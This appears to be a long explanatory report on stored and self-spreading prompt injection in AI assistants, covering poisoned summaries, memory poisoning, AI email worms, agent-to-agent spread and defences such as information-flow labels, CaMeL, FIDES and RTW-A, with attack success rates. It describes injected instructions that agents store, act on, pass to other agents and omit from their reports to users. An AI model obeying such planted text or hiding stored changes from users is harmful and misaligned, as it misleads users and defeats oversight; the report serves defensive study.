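In an invented example, someone emails a housing association's repairs office from an unknown address, falsely claiming that Alder Roofing is now the association's emergency roofer. Mira, who works in the office, asks her AI assistant to summarise the week's messages about contractors. One of the summary's nine lines reads, "Emergency roofing: Alder Roofing." Mira saves the summary on the shared drive as "Contractor update". In November a ceiling starts to leak, and her colleague Sam asks the assistant whom to call. It finds Mira's document and answers, "Alder Roofing."

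Sam sees an answer that cites a colleague's document. The sender's unfamiliar address was the best clue that something was wrong, but the model left it out of the summary. If the association later blocks the sender and deletes the email, the model will still give the same answer from the document.

The stranger could lie, or could add an instruction telling the model how to write the summary. Only the instruction would be prompt injection. Both reach the shared drive the same way, but a filter that looks for instructions isn't designed to catch the lie.

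Mira chose which messages to summarise, but software often makes that choice. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes email assistants that search the user's mailbox for anything related to a prompt. Unless the software restricts the search, a stranger's message can enter the model's input next to messages from colleagues.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, reduce such attacks to three events in a fixed order:

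W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

W is a write that stores outsider-influenced text in a file f, R is a later read that brings f into a model's input, and A is an action with consequences. The sign ≺ means "comes before". In the example, f is "Contractor update" and A is Sam's call to the roofer. Ordinary permissions do not stop the sequence because the association allows each event on its own. Mira may save documents, the assistant may read the drive, and Sam may call a roofer. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because the file does nothing until a model reads it.

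### Stored attacks on websites

Websites have long faced a similar problem, called stored cross-site scripting. An attacker posts a comment containing code, and the site saves it. When another visitor opens the page, the browser receives the code from the site and runs it as if the site's owners had written it. As with the roofer, the harmful text takes effect after the attacker has left, and it comes from a trusted source.

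Websites can effectively prevent code in a comment from running by converting certain characters before displaying it, so that the browser shows the code as text. Language models have no equivalent defense. Schneier (2025) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that these systems cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that nobody has a way to block such attacks as a class.

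Stored code also has to survive almost character for character, whereas a false claim still works after a model has reworded it.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorts known attacks by how they persist. Some take effect only when a search retrieves the stored text, as with "Contractor update". Others don't need retrieval, for example because the software loads the same file in every session. A third group uses code repositories, as in the AgentHopper demonstration, where Git repositories stored the attacker's text and passed it to other coding assistants.

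### Emails that copy themselves

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) describes an early demonstration with a mock email application. The assistant read a prepared message containing instructions, requested the user's contacts from the application and composed an email to each contact with the same instructions. The researchers supplied the application's responses themselves instead of using a real mail program.

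*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an attack that spreads through email retrieval, called Morris II after the 1988 internet worm. The attacker sends an email containing malicious instructions, which the recipient's software stores in a searchable mailbox. When the recipient later asks a model to draft an email on another subject, the search may retrieve the malicious email, and the model may copy its instructions into the draft along with private details from other messages. If the recipient sends the draft, the next person's mailbox stores it, and the attack is now carried by model-written text from a real colleague.

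The researchers tested the attack using 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Each employee's mailbox held 50 sent emails, 50 received emails and the malicious email. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote new emails, expanded drafts and answered messages. The attack succeeded if the output contained both the copied instructions and private information. When the model received 20 emails as context, this happened in about one in five replies and expanded drafts.

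This rate depends heavily on the small size of the mailboxes. Choosing 20 of 100 emails at random would include the malicious one 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, it would do so 0.2% of the time, so the attack would depend much more on how well the email matched the user's request. The email's opening words strongly affected whether the search returned it. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included an email that began with a description of Enron 77.1% of the time, but one that began with friendly greetings 19.5% of the time.

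In a separate test of how long the instructions survive, Cohen and colleagues passed the email along chains of 20 employees, in 50 random orders. They placed it in the model's input at every step, so the test did not measure whether the search would find it. The attack worked more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received. With ten emails in the input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64% by the end.

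*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) summarises the latest version, which renames the attack RAGworm. It reports that each infected email client compromises 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five emails, compromising 20 clients would take about 100 emails, so the attack can only spread this fast among people who use the assistant for most of their mail.

The researchers ran the 2024 experiments on an email client they had built, to avoid releasing a worm. For the newer version, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's repository for *Here Comes the AI Worm* lists a complete demonstration on Gemini Workspace, the assistant in Google's office software. The repository also offers a filter against such worms. In their tests, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cases. At that rate, an office that generates 10,000 harmless emails a day would get about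 170 false alarms daily.

### Planted memories

The attack takes fewer steps when an assistant has long-term memory, because nobody has to save a document. The security organisation OWASP calls this memory poisoning, which *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes as lasting corruption of an agent's memory that influences later decisions.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split the attack into stages. A user shares a document that contains text meant to make the assistant store a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand. In a later conversation, the software has to retrieve that memory, and the model has to act on it:

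P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

The highest storage rate, 99.8%, came from 500 attempts to change what the assistant believes about the user or how it talks to them, with GPT-5.5 managing its own memory. When a separate program managed the memory, the rate was 75.0%.

Another 200 attempts aimed to change what an agent does, for example where it uploads files. The table shows the results for models that managed their own memory. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject:

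| Model | False memory stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The paper's statement that false memories led to the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations comes from the final column, which shows what a model does once the memory is in its input. Multiplying the columns gives about 4% for Claude and 79% for GPT-5.4. The paper's own end-to-end rates are somewhat lower, from 3.0% to 66.0%. For unrelated requests, they were 5% or less. Claude's protection came almost entirely from not storing false memories, since it acted on most of those it retrieved.

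The surrounding software also affects how many false memories a model stores. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the result shows that real products have the weakness, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks on them succeed.

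Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped unevenly. One warning, refined over many rounds, cut the storage rate for Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an example from office work. While answering a question about an outside source, an agent stores an unrelated rule. Later, when the user asks for a new calendar event, the rule makes the agent invite the attacker as well. The paper also reports tests with email, shared documents and forms.

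### Summaries that leave out the attack

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories in an assistant by email and checked what it told the user. They ran a real mail server and mixed one malicious email into an inbox of ordinary ones. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its memory in text files. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its report to the user, and behaved differently in a new session because of it.

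Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 75.0% of the time when the user asked the agent to check the inbox, and 87.5% of the time when the agent checked it on a schedule. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran in Anthropic's agent software, the figures were 48.2% and 71.4%. Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model. The successful emails came from a model that the researchers had trained to write them.

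The choice of cases probably raised these rates. The researchers wrote 200 cases, kept the 108 in which directly inserting the false memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour, and used 56 of those for the test.

The attack was easier to detect in MiniMax-M2.5, a weaker model, because it tends to print its working notes. It stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases when the user asked for the check, but its reports gave no sign of this in only 21.4%. Attacks are harder to notice when an assistant writes short, tidy reports.

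Users can get some of this protection by asking the agent to list what it checked and what it did. This reduced the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user has to read the report and then delete the memory.

Other attacks are meant to control the text that the reader sees. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) includes two such tasks, both using a collection of emails. In one, a planted message is meant to replace the answer to a user's question. In the other, it is meant to add the attacker's text, including a link, to the emails the assistant drafts.

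Readers have reasons to trust a summary more than the email behind it. An email shows its sender, its clumsy wording can make a reader suspicious, and the mail program may attach a warning or move it to the spam folder. The summary removes these signs and appears in the product's own panel, under a label such as "Summary by Copilot", with the stranger's claim in the same style as the colleagues' claims next to it. People also ask for summaries to avoid opening the emails. This explanation is inferred from how the products display text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used models to judge whether a report would alert the user, so their figures do not measure how many people would notice.

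### Messages that spread among agents

Agents that keep files and write to one another can pass on an attack without human help. Three sets of experiments from 2026 tested this in closed environments. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw. Zha and Wang attacked three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to files and tools). They are withholding the frameworks' names until the developers have fixed the faults. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and persuade others to adopt.

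| Study | Test environment | Models | Longest chain tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wei and colleagues | Unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network | Five, including MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 | 5 hops | 63% of 2,250 attacks succeeded |
| Zha and Wang | Three frameworks, with the researchers' own accounts | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 hops | Spread within each framework and between different ones |
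| Papadopoulos and colleagues | A team of six coding agents, and a chain of agents meeting in pairs | Several, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 10 hops | Depended on the model and the idea |

In *AgentWorm*, an attack counted as successful only if the victim agent wrote the attacker's text into a file that it loads at the start of every session, carried out an unwanted task after a restart, and passed the text to another agent. The attacking agent had up to three attempts, and success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. On the first attempt alone, the rate for Kimi-K2.5 was 22%. In each of 90 further trials, the agent reread the stored text at every start and had still not removed it after five restarts.

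The chains averaged 3.0 hops when agents had to pass on the instructions in their own words, and 4.8 hops when agents recommended a software package whose contents stayed the same.

Papadopoulos and colleagues saw similar drift. Their chain experiment wiped an agent's chat after each session, so an idea could survive only in files that the agent had written and would read again, which is reingestion in the strict sense. In one run, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of a particular kind of computer. In some chains, the original idea faded but the request to pass the message on survived. Some of the most successful messages included a request to copy the text word for word, to limit this drift.

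Overtly harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. In the coding team, the idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. The researchers describe the risk as real but currently limited.

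Warnings worked much less well in *AgentWorm*. The strictest one, which told agents not to change their own configuration at the request of others, only lowered the attack's success rate on four models from 65% to 37%. By the time a model read the warning again, the attacker's text was often in the same file, and the model treated both as equally authoritative.

Whether an attack grows or dies out depends on how many agents each infected agent meets (k) and the probability that it infects each one (p). The expected number of new infections per agent is

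R = k × p

An outbreak grows if R is above 1. With five contacts and the 84% success rate for MiniMax, R is 4.2. If busy channels and watchful people lowered p to 10%, the same five contacts would give an R of 0.5, and the outbreak would fade. Partly for these reasons, Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect real attacks to spread more slowly than those in their tests.

Different kinds of agent can sustain an outbreak together when neither kind could alone. Suppose that each infected email assistant or coding agent infects, on average, 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other. R is 0.6 within each kind, but each infection leads to an average of 1.1 new ones in total. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calculates an overall growth factor of 1.092 for a similar case. Isolating the agents from outside messages and limiting what they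 store reduces it to 0.381.

### Demonstrations and confirmed incidents

Matsuoka sorts the evidence into controlled experiments, observations of real systems, confirmed incidents and untested hypotheses. By early August 2026, he had found no public case of an attack that lay dormant in an AI system, was triggered later and then caused destruction across many machines. Parts of that sequence had occurred separately, including self-spreading software packages and attacks that persisted in an agent's stored data. His criterion is demanding and would exclude an attack that only led a housing association to hire the wrong roofer.

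Researchers have carried out several successful attacks on products in public use. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), an email to a Gmail account made Gemini open a web address containing the subject line of another message, which disclosed that subject line to the attacker. The paper describes how a worm could use the same weakness, but the researchers did not run one. They reported their findings to Google. According to the abstract that Schneier quotes, Google deployed specific countermeasures, after which the researchers rated the remaining risk "Very Low-Medium".

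The closest parallel to Alder Roofing is in a 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on outsiders planting recommendations in assistants' memories. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that such attacks are practical in realistic settings, which is weaker than evidence that one harmed a particular customer.

None of Matsuoka's incident categories is specific to support tickets, but tickets make it easy for strangers to introduce attack text because a customer writes the first message.

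### How much depends on settings

Many of these demonstrations need software that saves text automatically, sends messages without approval or has broad permissions. Morris II, for example, spreads only if a person or program sends the draft. In Outlook and Gmail, the user normally does this and may notice a list of private details at the end of the email.

Zha and Wang tested agents without such permissions. Switching off messaging stopped the attacker's text from spreading, though it stayed in the agent's files, while switching off file writing stopped it from persisting but still let it spread. Only the most restrictive setting stopped both, and it also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

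OpenClaw offers a sandbox that discards the agent's changes to its files at the end of each session, and this stopped every attack in *AgentWorm*. Limiting which commands an agent may run was much less effective. It blocked the unwanted tasks, but the agents still stored the attacker's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%.

To find out how common these protections are, Zhang, Wei and colleagues searched GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files and found 82 that they could analyse:

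| Protection | Files that enable it |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0 (0%) |
| Limits on commands | 3 (3.7%) |
| Login for access to the agent | 51 (62.2%) |

The login does not stop this attack, which arrives through messages that the agent already accepts. Many of the configuration files are templates or backups, and people who publish their configuration may differ from other users. Even if the sample were random, finding no sandbox in 82 files would be consistent with up to about 4% of configurations having one. Still, the risky settings appear to be normal among OpenClaw users. There is no comparable count for office assistants such as Copilot, whose settings companies do not usually publish.

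Automatic saving is an ordinary feature of other products too, including Claude Code with its auto memory. The attack on the housing association needs none of these settings, because Mira saved the document herself and Sam made the call. People slow an attack down and may notice it, but they can also do things by hand that the software is not allowed to do.

### Testing across sessions

A test of one request at a time would pass both requests in the housing association's case, because each answer accurately repeats its source.

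Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in earlier security benchmarks. Some check only whether an attack causes an immediate harmful action. Others start with a memory that already contains false text, so they do not test whether an attacker could have put it there. A test of the whole path needs to:

- deliver the text through a real channel, such as an email in an inbox full of ordinary messages
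- let the product decide what to save under its normal settings
- record both what it saved and what it told the user
- start a new session, ideally as a different user, in which the original email is no longer in the model's input
- retrieve the stored text with the product's own search, from among other documents
- try later requests on related and unrelated subjects
- repeat everything without the malicious email, to see what the assistant would have done anyway

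The number of later requests matters because a stored text can go unused for a long time. If one in 200 requests is about roofers, a test with 50 random requests has a 78% chance of including none of them (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Testers therefore have to write requests that match the planted text, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, and estimate separately how often users would make such requests.

Salem and colleagues showed that ordinary-looking outputs can carry hidden information into a later session, so testers cannot rely on reading the stored text to detect an attack. Comparing what the assistant does with and without that text is more reliable.

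At the end of the test, the testers should delete the stranger's email. If the assistant still recommends Alder Roofing, the product has kept a copy of the claim somewhere else.

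## Recording where text came from

To find the remaining copy, the housing association would need a record that links "Contractor update" to the stranger's email. Office products keep only parts of such a record. For example, Zendesk's event log shows which replies a model drafted, and ServiceNow links an article to its case.

In another invented example, Elif manages loans at a museum. She asks an assistant to summarise an email about prices from a crating company and a confidential valuation of a vase, then saves the summary on the shared drive. A full record of its origin would contain:

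| Field | Entry for Elif's summary | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The assistant, at Elif's request | Telling model-written text from a person's |
| Model | Name and version | Knowing when a model reads its own text |
| Time | 4 March, 10:12 | Spotting outdated text |
| Sources | The email and version 3 of the valuation | Checking and deleting |
| Approval | Elif saved it without checking the figures | Separating checked text from text that someone merely kept |
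| Trust and access | Includes an outsider's text; only Elif and the director may read it | Limiting what software does with it |

Approval is the hardest field to fill in accurately, because a click does not prove that anyone read the text. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Those prompts concern commands, but a "Keep it" button next to a draft encourages the same habit.

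Ordinary work soon separates the text from its record. If Elif pastes a paragraph of the summary into an email, the record isn't copied with it. If the director rewrites half of the summary, the record stays with the file but describes the earlier version. File system attributes usually disappear when someone emails the file or uploads it to another service.

A separate database can identify copies of a text by their hash, a short code that software calculates from the text. An exact copy has the same hash wherever it is stored, but changing even one comma changes the hash.

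### How labels pass from inputs to outputs

Software can keep the trust and access field up to date by calculating it from the sources. This method, information-flow control, is decades older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. Each piece of data gets a label with two parts: its integrity i (trusted or untrusted) and the set R of people who may read it. When a model combines two inputs, the output's label is

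(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (the lower of i₁ and i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The sign ∩ means that only people in both sets may read the result. For Elif's summary, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Anyone can send the museum an email, and the prices are public, so the email's label is (untrusted, everyone).
2. The valuation's label is (trusted, {Elif, director}).
3. The summary takes the lower trust level and the smaller set of readers: (untrusted, {Elif, director}).
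4. When Elif saves the summary, the software saves the label with it.
5. In May, the director asks the assistant about transport costs. The search retrieves the summary, and the new answer inherits its label.

Costa and colleagues describe two rules that software can check before an agent acts. One allows actions with consequences, such as placing an order, only if the decision is based on trusted data. The other allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Under these rules, the assistant could show the summary to the director but could not send it to the crating company or order crates based on it.

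The model cannot raise the trust level by rewording the text. Girrens and Wang (2026) state in *SPA* that a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted.

However, these labels record only where text came from, so they don't show whether the model made a mistake. If both of Elif's sources were trusted and the model misread €200,000 as €2 million, the summary would still be labeled trusted. So would a chatbot's answer that invented a refund period, if the chatbot had read only official pages. A company could address this by adding a middle level for model-written text that nobody has checked. The method allows this because it requires only that any two labels combine into a definite third one, and Kim and colleagues' software lets users define their own levels.

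### What CaMeL and FIDES achieve

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL splits work between two models. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out. A "quarantined" model processes untrusted text but cannot use tools. As the program runs, software tracks which values depend on which sources and checks each tool call against security policies. A malicious email can therefore distort a summary but can't add a step to the program.

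Most of the published tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL with 15 open models, 13 of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. But without an attack, agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks and used about 94,000 tokens per task, while undefended agents completed 59.4% and used about 28,000. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for.) Small models often failed to write a program that ran.

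Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 with CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, about half as many as it completed with the policy checks off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the main model choose its steps as it goes. When a tool returns text that would lower the trust level of the model's input, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model summarise the text.

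With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. (AgentDojo counted three in the last case, which Costa and colleagues rejected after reading the logs.) The share of tasks completed without an attack was:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
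| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where the ordinary agent could already use most tools. The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, so it would have to distrust more types of data.

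Overhead varies widely with the task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives costs for 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer through its screen, with up to five attempts at each. CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES cost $76.07. FIDES cost more because it read about 52 million tokens, compared with about 3 million for CaMeL.

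CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of the applications on Slack. The coordinating agent treated the summary as untrusted, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

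Reingestion causes the same loss when a saved document returns in a user's message. The researchers propose sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, with the labels attached. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Although the flaw is real, the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it.

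### Labels that survive between sessions

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so the results above do not show whether a label stays with text saved to a file. CaMeL tracks values while its program runs. FIDES's formal model updates the labels of stored data, but in its evaluation, software labelled the data afresh each time a tool read it. If the software labels a file only by its location, Elif's summary could be labelled a trusted museum document when it is read again.

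Girrens and Wang's SPA saves each result with its label and restores both when a later request needs them. For example, an agent might save the details of an invoice on Monday and receive the request to pay it on Tuesday. SPA's planning model receives only a description of the saved invoice, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot change the plan, and the label prevents the agent from paying into an account whose number came from an untrusted email.

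To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's tasks into several requests. Turning on the label checks reduced the attacks' success rate only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because planning before reading had already stopped nearly all of them. But the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks were a weak test of text that does harm later, so the labels' benefit may be larger than measured. Each test also ran within one session.

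Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, keeps labels between sessions by storing them on disk with each file. It replaces the command line through which an agent runs programs. When the agent runs a program, the output gets the labels of every file the program opened and every site it contacted. Flowsh checks changes to files before applying them, and asks the user when a change would break a rule.

Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. With a simulated user who always made the right decision, the agent completed 88.2% of the runs and asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task. An agent with unrestricted access had to ask about every action the software couldn't guarantee was safe. It completed 96.1% of the runs and asked 6.7 times per completed task.

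With nobody to ask, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output once the model had read the planted text. The agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted public data. When a task combined untrusted and confidential data, as Elif's summary does, it completed only six of 27 runs. Across the experiments, Flowsh increased running time by 17% to 34% and the number of tokens by 17% to 55%. Only one of the 11 kinds of task involved more than one session, so the experiments provide little evidence on persistence.

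### Why nearly everything ends up untrusted

Labels become stricter each time text is combined, and ordinary use never relaxes them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet trace precisely which inputs influenced a model's output, so software has to assume that all of them did.

Suppose that a share u of a wiki's pages is untrusted and that each answer draws on five pages chosen independently. As with model-written documents, the chance of drawing at least one untrusted page is 1 − (1 − u)⁵, and one is enough to make the whole answer untrusted. If 10% of the pages are untrusted, 41% of new answers will be. If employees save those answers until 20% of the wiki is untrusted, the figure rises to 67%. For any u between zero and one, new answers are more likely to be untrusted than existing pages, so reingestion keeps raising the share. Eventually, so many pages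 are labeled "untrusted" that the label no longer helps anyone decide which ones to check. The set of permitted readers shrinks in a similar way.

Finer labels slow this process. Software can label each field of an email separately, so that a verified sender's address remains trusted when the message body does not. FIDES can also limit how much an untrusted text conveys. If the main model needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, the isolated model may answer only yes or no, so it cannot pass on a hidden instruction, although its answer can still be wrong. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes keeping untrusted text away from the planning model as the main way to stop that model's label from becoming too restrictive.

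The remaining option is for someone to check the text and then raise its label. Elif could compare the summary with its sources and mark it as trusted. This works only if she does the comparison, which takes time that the summary was supposed to save.

### A defence for text that returns later

Zha and Wang designed a defence, RTW-A, against the worms they had built. It marks a file as tainted if the text came from outside or from a model that had read outside text. The main rule is

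tainted file + model about to read it + permission for high-risk actions → deny

High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing files that load automatically. The agent can read the file only after giving up permission to take these actions. Programs can still open the file to check it, as long as they don't show its text to the model.

Other rules cover text that an agent has to load or read:

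- Nobody can change the agent's core instructions while it is running.
- Permission to write temporary task files expires automatically.
- Notes that the model writes go into a "candidate" memory, which does not load automatically. Software moves a note into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, limited authority and an expiry date. The model can propose a note but not approve it.
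- After reading a new email or web page, the agent can still summarise it but needs approval for high-risk actions until its context is reset or an outside check clears the text.

RTW-A blocked every attack chain that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, and the agents continued their ordinary work. However, the researchers applied it to only one of their three frameworks and did not report success rates, false alarms or delays. They also prove that no worm can complete the sequence of writing, reading and acting if the software intercepts every relevant read and action and the labels stay with the files.

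The proof covers only actions by agents. Under RTW-A, the housing association's assistant, without its high-risk permissions, could still read "Contractor update" and tell Sam to call Alder Roofing. The label would help Sam only if the assistant included it in the answer.

### Metadata, watermarks and detectors

When a record has become separated from its text, the words themselves may still show that a model wrote them. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model adds while choosing words. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. If g of a text's T words come from the favoured halves, a detector with the key calculates

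z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. If 130 do, z is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 90,000 cases. If a colleague then replaces half of the words, the expected count falls to 115 and z to 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about once in 60 cases. An unedited 50-word email with the same share of favoured words would also score 2.1. Code is harder still to mark, because a line such as `timeout = 30` can be written in few other ways.

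The three methods survive different kinds of reuse:

| Method | Copying the words | Paraphrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Lost, unless the software copies it too | Lost in a new file, outdated in the old one | Same as paraphrase |
| Watermark | Survives if the passage is long enough | Weakens as words change | Usually lost, though the translating model may add its own |
| Detector without a key | Still works, but poorly on short passages | Less reliable | Depends on the language and on who or what translated the text |

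Visokay and colleagues found that detectors also disagree widely about text that people and models wrote together. Neither a watermark nor a detector can identify a text's sources or show whether anyone approved it. Only metadata can record that information, and it is easier to lose than a watermark.

### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a later date for systems already on the market.

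The article makes no general exception for internal business documents, so the provider's duty can extend to an assistant that drafts a memo. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's text. Companies that use text generators have a narrower duty to disclose, which covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The museum would not have to label Elif's summary. Even if the assistant's provider marks the summary, the mark shows only that a machine generated it.

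### How much authority returned text has

Developers also train models to give some text less authority. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default, so models should treat any instructions in them as information. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority either. Users can delegate authority, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a file.

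Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. The rule also covers other models' output, including replies from copies of Claude to which it has assigned work.

These rules depend on the model seeing where the quoted text begins and ends. If a colleague pastes an old model-written plan into a message without quotation marks, the plan looks like the colleague's own instructions. The rules also cover commands more than facts, so a model can follow both documents and still repeat the lie about Alder Roofing.

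### Deleting the copies

A record of sources can also be used to find the texts that drew on a given source, so that they can be deleted or corrected. If Elif's summary of the valuation was used to write an email and a budget, deleting the valuation leaves its figures in the summary, the email and the budget.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in assistants with long-term memory. They planted random codes in users' past conversations, had the assistants store the conversations and summaries of their key facts, and then asked the assistants to forget the codes. Finally, they tried to extract the codes with direct questions, indirect questions and a fake debugging command.

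Deleting only the original text left the codes recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases. This was no better than deleting nothing, and the rate was this low because the summaries had omitted most of the codes. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, deleting the codes from every copy, and replacing them with "[REDACTED]" each reduced the rate to zero.

The deletion test used 50 conversation histories, two models and codes that software could find by exact matching. A real deletion request might concern an illness or a home address, which a summary is more likely to keep and may express in other words, so the 20% figure could be too low for such facts. The test also covered only one system, which tracked where its summaries were, so it would not have found a paragraph that someone had pasted into an email.

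### Practical choices and their costs

A company can keep model-written pages in a separate search index and search it only when the main index has no answer. This would have kept Nadia's list of caterers from displacing the event reports. The software has to record a page's origin when someone saves it. Users will also miss some good pages, because the ordinary model-written pages in the Naver experiment were correct more often than the originals.

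If each important statement links to its source, readers can check it and the company can find derived copies later. Each link has to specify a version, because the source may change. Some readers won't have permission to open the source. Most museum employees, for example, wouldn't have permission to open the valuation.

For payments and messages, software can require that critical details come from the user. In CapLite, a system built by Xu and colleagues, an agent can use a recipient, account or amount only if the user included it in the request or confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded, and it used fewer tokens than an undefended agent, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. It also does not restrict the wording of a message, so a false claim can still pass into the next document.

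Expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed error stays in use. If 2,000 wiki pages expire every six months and each review takes five minutes, employees will spend about 333 hours a year reviewing them. The company can save much of that time by letting unchecked model-written pages expire first, but it will lose some accurate pages that nobody had time to review.
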